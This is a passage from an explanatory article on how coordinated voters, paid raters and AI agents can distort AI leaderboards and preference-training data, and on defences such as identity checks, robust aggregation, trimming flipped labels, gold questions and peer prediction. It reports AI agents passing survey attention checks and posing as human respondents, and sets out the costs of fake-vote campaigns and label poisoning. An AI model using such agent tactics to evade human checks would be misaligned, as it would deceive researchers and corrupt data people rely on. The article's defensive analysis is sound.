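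The votes that Arena has counted from direct chats since May 2026 are probably harder to abuse. Direct-chat users have to log in, and the site turns only a tenth of their chats into battles, so someone would have to start about 10,000 chats to get 1,000 battles.

Smaller sites have adopted stricter rules. TTS Arena, which ranks computer-generated voices, says on its *Voting* page that voters need a Hugging Face account at least 30 days old. They must listen to enough of both clips before choosing, and they can't skip. Votes change the public ratings only if the text came unmodified from the site's own collection, which prevents people from picking prompts that favor one model. Arena could copy the age requirement fairly easily, and it would force a group to create its accounts a month before a launch. Copying the prompt rule would exclude votes on visitors' own questions, which are what make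 Arena's votes useful.

### Checks on paid raters

An employer knows far more about its raters, including their names and payment details, than Arena knows about its visitors. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research, advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked".

These checks make fake accounts expensive, but they don't show who or what did the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but others were probably copying the question into a chatbot and pasting back its answer.

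If many raters ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better, their mistakes will be biased in the same direction. Those mistakes would then shift the result much as a coordinated minority does, even though the raters had never communicated.

### AI agents as respondents

Most checks on survey participants date from when the main worry was inattention. A typical check hides an instruction, such as "select 'strongly disagree' here", in a long question. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI agent he built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, for about five cents per completed survey. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* states that advanced bots can now solve CAPTCHAs as well.

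Newer tests have worked better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison of human respondents with 240 runs by AI agents, in which 98% of the people on Prolific passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of the agents. Hardly any of the people on Prolific connected from the kind of server address that agents typically use. These results suggest that agents made up little of Prolific's pool at the time. But agents are improving quickly, so the check may not work for long, and it would not catch someone who watches the video themselves but asks a chatbot for advice.

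Reading the answers is becoming a less useful way to tell whether a person wrote them. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared real answers from three surveys with answers written by several AI models. Existing detectors easily recognized simple AI use, but they did little better than guessing when an agent took on the persona of a whole respondent. The agents still behaved differently from people across the survey. A method that combined several of these behavioral signs scored 0.14 higher than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

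No single check catches every agent. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different models fail different attention checks, which is a reason to combine several. Asking respondents whether they are AI also helps, since agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often admitted it and declined surveys meant for people. But someone running a campaign would choose an agent that does neither.

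Arena has less evidence for detecting coordinated voters than a survey does, because a survey records dozens of answers from each person, while a battle yields one prompt and one click. An agent can also write a new, natural-sounding prompt every time, so filters for repeated prompts would catch little. Tests of voting patterns should work better, because a campaign's votes have to favor its model whether a person or a program casts them. Cheap agents make it easier to spread those votes over many accounts, so it becomes more important to make each account hard to get.

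### One account per person

Phone numbers and email addresses are weak proof that two accounts belong to different people. Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to provide stronger proof. An organisation checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, then issues a digital credential. In the more private designs, the person uses the credential to give each website a different code. A website can then recognise a second account from the same person without learning their name, and two websites can't match their codes. Some schemes check government documents, while World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises.

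Such a scheme would raise the account price in the cost formula from a few cents to whatever a real person charges to lend a credential. At 100 battles per person, the campaign for the established model would need 450 people, and the one for the new model would need 50. If each person charged $20, the accounts would cost $9,000 for the established model and $1,000 for the new one. That would deter a hobbyist, but probably not a company that expects a high rank to bring in customers.

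Identity checks would also burden honest visitors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous. Some would stop asking about their health or their employer, and others wouldn't come. People without the right documents, or in countries where the scheme doesn't operate, would have no vote, and the ranking would reflect their languages and needs less. Arena also publishes some of its users' prompts after removing personal details. A leak linking those prompts to verified identities would do more harm than one linking them to throwaway email addresses. Rivals might also object if a scheme linked to the head of one AI developer decided who could vote on every developer's models.

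Losing honest votes would also give each remaining false vote more influence. If a compulsory check drove away half of the honest voters, each false vote would move a score about twice as far. The check would then protect the ranking better than before only if it stopped more than half of the false votes.

Arena already has votes from people with and without accounts, so it could look for signs of manipulation by fitting a separate ranking to each group, without excluding anyone. If a model did far better among anonymous voters, that would be a reason to look more closely, although the two groups may also honestly like different things.

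### Real people who organise

Identity checks can stop fake accounts, but they can't stop a campaign by real people using their own identities. Suppose 1,000 fans of a new model each vote in five battles, and the model appears in one battle out of five. Each fan would vote on it about once, giving it about 1,000 votes in total. That many false votes would raise an average model by about 7 points and a new one by much more. Each fan would have one account, a real identity and a single vote for the model, the same record as thousands of honest visitors.

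Coordinated votes are hard to detect because the site doesn't know which votes to count together. Suppose visitors normally choose a model in 55% of its battles, and a group adds 1,000 votes for it to 20,000 honest ones. The model's win rate rises to 57%, which could just as well come from a better version of the model or a change in who visits. If the site could count the group's votes separately, it would easily notice that all 1,000 favored the model, when it would expect about 550, give or take 31.

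To tell a coordinated group from other voters, the site needs something its members share, such as the day they signed up or the page that sent them. But honest newcomers who all followed a link from the same article share those things too. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation spread across a group is hard to detect, and they know of no existing protection against people who vote sincerely on prompts chosen to suit one model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real users.

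Arena's terms forbid such payments, but unpaid fans who honestly prefer the model's answers break no rule.

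## Aggregation rules that limit a minority's weight

With the right aggregation rule, a site can limit the effect of any small group of voters, even if it can't tell organised fans from unconnected visitors.

### Means, medians and pairwise votes

Suppose nine people score an answer from 0 to 100, and their scores are 50, 52, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 60 and 62. The mean and the median are both 56. Two more people then enter 100 to push the result up. The mean rises to 64, but the median rises only to 57. If the scale had no upper limit and the two had each entered 1,000, the mean would be about 228 and the median would still be 57. Only the number of votes on each side affects the median, so an extreme vote has no more effect than a mild one.

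The median's protection depends on the honest votes lying close together. If 50 people give a score of 20 and 51 give a score of 80, the median is 80. Adding two false votes of 0 lowers the median to 20, but lowers the mean only from 50.3 to 49.3. The median also offers no protection when hardly anyone votes, since a single voter then sets the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that neither the mean nor the plain median puts a fixed limit on how far one voter can move the result.

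Pairwise votes are harder to protect in this way. A vote on Arena records only which answer won, so there is no extreme vote to ignore. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a model that wins 51% of its votes and one that wins 95% both have a median of 1, so the median can't rank them. The Bradley-Terry model already limits the pull of each vote, because the gap between the result and the predicted probability of that result can never exceed 1, but the pulls of a group's votes still add up.

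A site could instead calculate a separate set of model scores from each voter's votes and take the median. This would require each voter to compare many models, but in the old Arena records, the average user cast 3.5 votes, enough to cover at most seven of 129 models.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules that pick one winner from three or more options, which voters may rank in any order. If every option can win and no single voter always gets their way, then in at least one situation a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Economists call a rule with no such situations strategyproof.

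A leaderboard has hundreds of candidates for first place, so no reasonable rule for choosing the winner can be fully strategyproof. However, the theorem guarantees only that voters can sometimes gain by voting falsely. It doesn't establish how often they can or how many false votes it takes, and some rules are much harder to manipulate than others.

The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of choice. A simple majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and so is the median when each voter has a favorite point on a line and likes other points less the further away they are. If the median is 56, someone whose favorite is 60 gains nothing by entering 100, because 60 is already above the median and raising it doesn't move the median.

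Making a rule strategyproof is a separate goal from limiting how far a group can move the result. A strategyproof rule gives voters no reason to lie about their preferences, but it may do little against a coordinated minority. People who want a certain model to win, perhaps because they have bet on it, can rank it first without lying.

### Raters who want to steer the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to training. In the paper's model, each of k raters values certain features of an answer and labels n comparisons. The developer wants the language model that gives the raters the highest average reward.

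One of their examples has two raters and two answers. Answer A has 0.5 units of each of two features, while answer B has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 values only the first feature and rater 2 only the second.

| What rater 1 reports | Apparent total for A | Apparent total for B | Answer chosen | True reward, rater 1 | True reward, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
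| A false dislike of the second feature | 0.50 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

Rater 1 gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike the feature that rater 2 wants, and rater 2 loses everything. The harm can be much greater. In a worst case constructed for one existing training method, a single dishonest rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about and leaves the group with almost no reward, even though a very good model was available. This requires the dishonest rater to disagree strongly with everyone else.

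Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 2.5% for 40 raters. This is because such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

They therefore proposed a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. For every feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights, and it then picks the language model that does best under the least favorable weights within the range of uncertainty. A rater can gain from lying by no more than an amount proportional to

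κ √(d / n),

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. With 100 times as many labels from each rater, the possible gain falls to a tenth.

The method loses some accuracy even if everyone is honest. Its shortfall from the best model is at most proportional to

√(d / k) + κ* k √(d / n),

leaving out slowly growing factors, where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model's answers. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimating each rater's preferences separately, and it grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total.

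These guarantees also assume that training can change each feature of an answer without affecting the others. This is seldom possible. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer too. The theory supports collecting many labels from each rater and keeping them separate, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a large language model.

### Giving low-ranked models less weight

For leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues tested a change inspired by elections in two Pacific island countries. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, while Nauru uses a harmonic version in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Political scientists found that candidates in both countries tried strategic voting and nomination, but these tactics seemed far less effective in Nauru.

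The earlier example of models A, B and C shows why. B beat A by 55 votes to 45, but adding C, a weaker version of A, put A first. Under the Borda count, B would have needed at least 67 of the 100 voters to stay ahead. With harmonic points, it would have needed 58. The harmonic rule therefore makes the tactic harder, though B's 55 voters would still have been too few.

Arena's voters don't submit full rankings, so Fleisig and colleagues had to adapt the rule. They first ranked the models by how many rivals each one beat head to head. They then multiplied the wins of the model in place r by

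(1 − β) + β / r

and fitted the Bradley-Terry scores as usual. With β at 0, every win counts fully. With β at 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1, one by the second model as 0.625, and one by the tenth model as 0.325. The table shows how far a model could rise when someone added up to ten copies of another model, and how much the weighting changed the ranking when nobody added any.

| β | Largest gain, in places | Average of the best gains | Pairs of models in a new order, out of 1,485 |
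|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues preferred a β of 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. A β of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it reduced both the largest and average gains and changed the original ranking half as much. Full harmonic weighting was worse than moderate weighting on every measure.

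The researchers tested the weighting only against added models. The weighting might help a campaign of false votes, because the weights depend on the votes. A group that raises its model in the first ranking also makes each of that model's wins count for more.

### Giving groups of prompts equal weight

To counter people who flood a site with prompts that suit one model, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic shows the likely effects.

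Suppose a model has taken part in 10,000 battles in ten languages, only 100 of them in Hungarian. It wins 80% of the Hungarian battles and half of those in each other language, or 50.3% overall. If its fans add 1,000 sincere Hungarian battles and it again wins 80%, its overall win rate rises to 53%. If each language has equal weight, its average is 53% both before and after the campaign. Equal weighting therefore keeps the campaign from changing the model's score, but it also gives the model the same increase without a campaign.

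Equal weighting also makes false votes in small groups more powerful. Adding 100 false wins in Hungarian raises the evenly weighted average by one percentage point, compared with half a point if all battles count the same. A third option is to fix each language's weight at its normal share of use, which is 1% for Hungarian in this example. The 1,000 sincere battles would then have no effect, and the 100 false wins would add only 0.1 points. Somebody would have to decide each language's normal share and update it as the site's audience changed.

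Grouping works only if the site's groups match the kinds of battles a campaign targets. A campaign could avoid a rule about languages by targeting a type of task instead. Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a version of the Bradley-Terry model that needs no fixed groups. It pools the scores of similar prompts and answers, so each additional battle of the same kind has less effect than the one before. Measuring the similarity of so many answers may take a lot of computation, and this version is also untested.

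### Training when some labels are false

For DPO, Yang and colleagues limit the damage from false labels without trying to find them. Their method relies on a simplified model in which the developer can calculate, before training, how much each flipped label could matter. The effect depends on how different the two answers are, so flipping a comparison between two nearly identical answers changes little.

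The developer first chooses K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. The simplest version of the method, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons whose flips would matter most and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. An attacker may still have flipped some of the remaining labels, but each can do only limited harm.

To test the method, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the flips fell on the most influential comparisons, Trim-K cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. The benefit was much smaller against an attacker who aimed at a particular result. In that case, adding Trim-K to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point reduced the distance by only 9%.

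Few coordinated minorities could supply 30% of the labels, and the researchers call that share a severe stress test. When fewer labels were false, the loss of honest data sometimes did more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess K. Guessing too low invalidates the guarantee, and guessing too high removes more honest labels. The guarantee applies only to models that adjust weights on fixed features, although the researchers also ran preliminary tests on small networks without that restriction.

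Earlier theoretical work similarly assumes a limit on the total amount of false data. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Mandal and others in which an attacker can alter both answers and labels, but only in a share ε of the comparisons. They also cite work by two other teams in which the attacker can only flip labels, again in a limited share of comparisons.

No rule that works from the labels alone can avoid some error. Suppose 57% of labels favor answer A over answer B, and up to 5% of all labels may be false. If 5% are false and all of them favor A, the share of honest labels favoring A is 52 out of 95, or 54.7%. If they all favor B, it is 57 out of 95, or 60%. On Arena's scale, those shares correspond to leads of 33 and 70 points. Collecting more labels doesn't narrow this range as long as 5% of them may be false.

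A limit on the total share also gives little protection on narrow subjects, where a few false labels can outweigh the honest ones.

### Tournesol: a cap on each person

Some public sites already use such rules. On Tournesol, run by a Swiss non-profit association, volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that has produced Tournesol's scores since September 2023.

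Tournesol starts by trusting people with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those of the World Health Organization. These users can vouch for others. A fully trusted user has a trust score of 1, and each person they vouch for receives

0.8 / (5 + the number of people they vouch for).

Someone who vouches for 10 fake accounts gives each a score of about 0.053, or 0.53 in total. Vouching for 100 raises the total only to 0.76. Even if the fake accounts vouch for others, that person can't add more than 4 units of trust to the whole system.

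People without enough trust may also vote, but Tournesol limits the extra weight they receive on each video to 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If 30 fully trusted people have rated a video, everyone else can have at most 5 votes between them. Three newcomers would each get a full vote, while 1,000 untrusted accounts would get 0.005 each. This works well against fake accounts, but an honest newcomer who arrives with 999 of them also gets only 0.005 of a vote. The limit is less effective on obscure videos, because if only two fully trusted people have rated one, untrusted accounts can together have 2.2 votes, more than half of the total.

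The system then calculates a separate set of scores from each person's comparisons, using a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, and puts them on a common scale. For that step it uses a modified median from the work of Allouah and colleagues. For a set of scores θₙ, the result is the value z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|.

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards zero, so a single voter can move it by at most L, and ten voters by at most 10L. If a video's only score is 100, the result is L, provided L is below 100. As more people vote, the pull towards zero matters less.

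Allouah and colleagues also proved that a system built this way finds the right scores if all voters agree and enough of them take part. They suspect that no system with such a cap can always recover the majority's view when voters disagree and each rates only a few items. Arena would face that situation, since its voters often disagree and most vote only a few times. A cap per person would limit one enthusiast who votes thousands of times, but not a thousand fans who vote once each.

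### Community Notes: agreement across a divide

Community Notes, which began on Twitter, now X, lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this a bridging rule. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core formula, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

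r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single line, which usually corresponds to political leaning. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings. The note's own score, iₙ, measures the helpfulness that leaning and generosity don't account for. The algorithm fits these numbers by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values.

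A note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and has to pass several other tests. Because of the penalty, it also needs enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97),

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is how far they exceed, on average, what the other terms predict. A note with an r̄ of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, while one with an r̄ of 0.5 needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to publish a note, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in a reconstruction of the core algorithm. A third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few. Only 9% of all notes are ever published, on average 26 hours after the post.

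Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied how a group could promote a note. Users' positions depend only on their past ratings, so coordinated accounts can build histories that make them look politically diverse and then support the same note. Among notes with scores below the median, fewer than ten such ratings could lift 7% to 10.7% above the threshold, depending on how extreme the accounts' positions were. None of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be lifted with so few ratings. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone numbers.

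These figures apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. After this study, it added a check based on ratings it requests from contributors. If a note's score among those raters differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't show the note. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of requested ratings. Arena's votes from ordinary chats have a similar advantage, because the site decides which chats become battles.

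A minority of raters may still be able to block helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom marked down every helpful note with a particular political leaning. When these biased raters made up about 20% of the total, almost none of the targeted notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a biased group as small as 5% of all raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

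The algorithm has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In another simulation, raters who weren't coordinating marked down all helpful notes. The filter removed most of them until they reached about 12% of all raters. By then they had changed so many decisions that their ratings matched the results, and the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether.

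Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones always knew which notes were truly helpful. But real raters can choose which notes to rate. The average note in the June 2025 data had about 71 ratings, so 15 people could supply about a fifth of the ratings on such a note, even though there were more than a million raters overall. Whether that would block the note depends on its margin above the threshold and on X's other checks.

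Bridging therefore makes it harder for one side to promote a note alone but easier for a minority to block one. A leaderboard with a similar rule might stop fans from raising their favorite model's rank, but rivals could keep that rank down by making the model's support look one-sided.

Laprevotte proposes to publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. The rule caps the weight of each rating, and a note must still qualify after an additional strongly negative rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75% of the notes X had published and about 36,000 others. It does less to stop a group than a single rater, because the standard version guarantees protection against only one added rating.

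### Honest people who vote like a campaign

Suppose 100 people score an answer. Ninety give it 50 and ten give it 90, so the mean is 54 and the median is 50. If somebody paid the ten, the median is the better result. But the ten may be blind people who use screen readers and value the answer's clear structure, which the others hardly notice. In that case, the high scores from the people to whom the answer matters most don't affect the median. The scores are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike.

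Taking the median of users' preferences in training can leave a minority with no influence, whereas an average would still give it some. In the earlier example of the assistant for college applicants, training on everyone's labels made the assistant mention the Pell Grant less. If the developer used the median instead, the minority who needed the grant would have no influence on how much the assistant mentioned it, however strongly they felt.

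Past votes don't distinguish saboteurs from honest minorities, because both can disagree consistently. Under the two-thirds filter in Community Notes, someone who honestly disagrees with the outcome 40% of the time loses their influence, just as a saboteur would. The bridging formula protects people on either side of its main line of disagreement, which is usually politics. But it doesn't separately account for people who differ from the rest by language, age or disability. X uses only one line because extra ones might pick up differences in tone or humor instead.

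The minority is sometimes right. If three of 40 raters are pharmacists and mark down a popular answer that recommends a dangerous dose, their labels look like a small group's attempt to suppress it, and a rule that discounts them would make the model worse. The developer needs information from outside the votes, such as the raters' qualifications or the correct dose, to distinguish the pharmacists from a coordinated campaign.

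## Outside checks and rewards for honest ratings

False prices on Manifold may have faded faster where traders could compare them with a Metaculus forecast. Traders could also earn money by correcting false prices. Rating pools usually have neither an outside estimate nor a reward for corrections, but their operators could commission separate estimates and pay people for honest ratings or for finding false ones.

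### Panels of known people

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a panel of 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They recruited the panel through Prolific, their employer, and paid £9 an hour. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns and picked the better one. An AI judge warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants.

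Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, but many other ranks depended on the participants' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. If an open site attracts mostly young people, its ranks could differ from a balanced panel's by several places even if every vote is honest.

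Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a panel of volunteers who are verified users of Scale's own chat application. Scale allows each person one account and occasionally asks them to compare their current model's answer with another's. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that these users are unpaid but get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. People with fewer than 20 comparisons each cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few heavy voters could hardly dominate the ranking.

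In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth. Without the corrections for length, formatting and loading time, the same votes put Gemini first. Scale AI's formula therefore determined whether Showdown agreed with the Prolific panel about the best model. Two months later, Gu (2025), a product manager at Scale, reported that Showdown's users consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models. To find out why, Scale examined the model's thinking effort, the type of task and the evaluation setting.

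A gap between two rankings can't prove that anyone cast false votes, so an analyst has to rule out each innocent explanation.

| Possible reason for a gap | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Different voters | Compare people of the same age and language |
| Different prompts | Give every model the same prompts |
| Different versions or settings | Run identical models on both sites |
| Different formulas | Fit both sets of votes in the same way |
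| Different dates | Compare votes from the same weeks |
| Chance | Compare the gap with both margins of error |

Panels from different months could be hard to compare if voters' standards rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes to study whether this happens. Higher standards should mostly add "both are bad" votes, since they apply to both answers.

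Small panels' results are heavily affected by chance. In the earlier example, 500 false votes raised the score of a model with 20,000 honest votes by about 8 points. Even a panel with the same tastes as Arena's visitors would need about 12,700 votes on that model for an 8-point gap to exceed the combined margin of error, and it would still detect the gap only about half the time. At ten minutes a vote and £9 an hour, those votes would cost about £19,000. Petrova and colleagues had only about 1,700 comparisons per model, enough to detect a gap of roughly 17 points. A panel can therefore detect a large distortion of a new model's score, but is unlikely to detect a distortion of the few points that separate Arena's leaders.

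### Experts and automatic tests

Surge AI, which sells labelling by skilled raters, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames voters' taste for bold headings, bullet points and emojis. Arena's founders, however, had reported in 2024 that visitors' votes agreed well with those of experts. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. The 52% disagreement is also weak evidence of organised voting, because visitors who sincerely like such formatting would produce it too.

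Automatic tests are immune to false votes, but they measure something different. Their agreement with Arena varies widely between studies. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports a Spearman's ρ of about 0.95 between the best tests' rankings and Arena's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found a Kendall's τ of only 0.43 to 0.54 between an AI judge's rankings and Arena's text leaderboard, which means they put 71% to 77% of pairs of models in the same order. A ρ of 0.95 typically corresponds to a τ of about 0.8, or about 90% of pairs in the same order.

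Part of that difference may come from the choice of models, since it is easier to agree on the order of models that are far apart in quality. The AI judge's ranking hardly changed (τ was above 0.9) when it compared every model with one fixed rival instead of with all the others, so the disagreement with Arena came mainly from the judge or the questions. That disagreement was large enough to hide most campaigns.

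High agreement between automatic tests and Arena is also only limited reassurance that Arena's votes are honest. Developers often cite a test's match with Arena as evidence of the test's quality, and the match is closer when the test questions come from prompts the public wrote. If false votes had distorted Arena's ranking, a test tuned to match it would reproduce some of the distortion.

### Questions with known answers

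Employers commonly test paid raters by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to use them for preference comparisons, where most questions have no single right answer. They argue that a gold question needs an answer that nearly every careful rater would give, and that it has to look like the rest of the work. They found candidates by picking the comparisons that a reward model was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded one for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most certain tenth.

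They then paid 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For half the group, the gold questions contained an open instruction to pick a certain answer.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions, raters who passed | Raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
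| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless raters better, but with 45 people in each version, the difference between versions could be due to chance.

Adding gold questions helps less when raters adjust their effort to the test. If careful work almost always earns the bonus, a rater can put in less effort and still be fairly likely to pass. Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little more than half. If the rater's effort stayed fixed, the variance would fall exponentially. The researchers suggest using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

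Gold questions are a weak defense against a coordinated minority, whose members can work carefully on everything except their target. If the target subject makes up 1% of the comparisons and the employer picks 100 gold questions at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them concerns it. The employer could write extra questions on sensitive subjects, but only where the answer is beyond dispute. A rater who wants to promote longer answers, or answers that mention a certain brand, can favor them only in close cases and still pass every test. And if earlier false labels have biased the reward model that picks the questions, the employer may pay a bonus for the false answer. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts screen the questions first.

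### Paying raters according to other raters

Peer prediction pays people for honest ratings by comparing each person's report with someone else's, so it doesn't need known answers. Simply paying for agreement doesn't work. In an example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, and so would earn more under pay-for-agreement by falsely reporting "good".

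Their method uses each rater's report to forecast the next person's report. The forecast chance of a "good" report is 71% after a "good" report and 54% after a "bad" one. The rater's payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next person reported. This makes the payments negative, but the operator can add a fixed sum to each one.

| Rater's report | Payment if the next report is "good" | Payment if the next report is "bad" |
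|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | −0.62 | −0.78 |

After a bad experience, an honest report earns an average of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or −0.69, while a false "good" earns −0.75. Honest reporting therefore earns more as long as the next rater is honest. But if all raters agree to say "good" every time, each earns −0.34, well above the honest average of −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude this way.

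Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for always giving the same answer. A rater earns 1 for agreeing with another rater on a task, minus the agreement expected from how often each gives each answer on other tasks. Suppose raters compare two responses, the better one is on the left half the time, and an honest rater recognises it 80% of the time.

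| What the two raters do | Actual agreement | Expected agreement | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One judges honestly, the other reverses every choice | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both always pick the left answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row shows how a group can defeat this method too. The proof that honest rating earns the most assumes that raters can't collude because they don't know who they are compared with. But two raters can both follow a rule such as "pick the longer answer" without any contact, and doing so earns them almost three times as much as honest work.

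A small group still earns less by following such a rule than by rating honestly, because the operator mostly compares its members with honest raters. If length has nothing to do with quality, those comparisons earn nothing on average. A group that makes up 10% of the raters earns 0.05 per comparison, while honest raters earn 0.16. Once the group exceeds about 26%, the rule pays better than honesty. The payments therefore work against a coordinated minority in a large pool, but may reward one on a specialised subject with only a handful of raters.

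Outside money can also outweigh what a rater loses by lying. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all the payments until lying costs a rater more than they could gain from it elsewhere. The operator then has to scale up every rater's payments and guess how large a bribe the payments must outweigh.

A more practical remedy is to have a panel of trusted raters check some of the work. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if each task has even a small chance of including someone who is sure to rate it honestly, full effort and honesty become essentially the only stable outcome in their model. In the example above, an operator who compared everyone only with trusted raters would pay 0.18 for honest work and nothing for following the length rule, however many raters followed it.

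### Recent work on rankings

Later researchers have adapted the idea to the kinds of judgment that AI developers collect. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) was the first to adapt it to comparisons between two items, using a bonus and a penalty that depend on two other people's reports. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extended payment to full rankings. A rater earns a point for each pair of answers that another rater puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair the other rater orders differently. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so two raters who disagree on one pair each earn 5 − 1 = 4 points.

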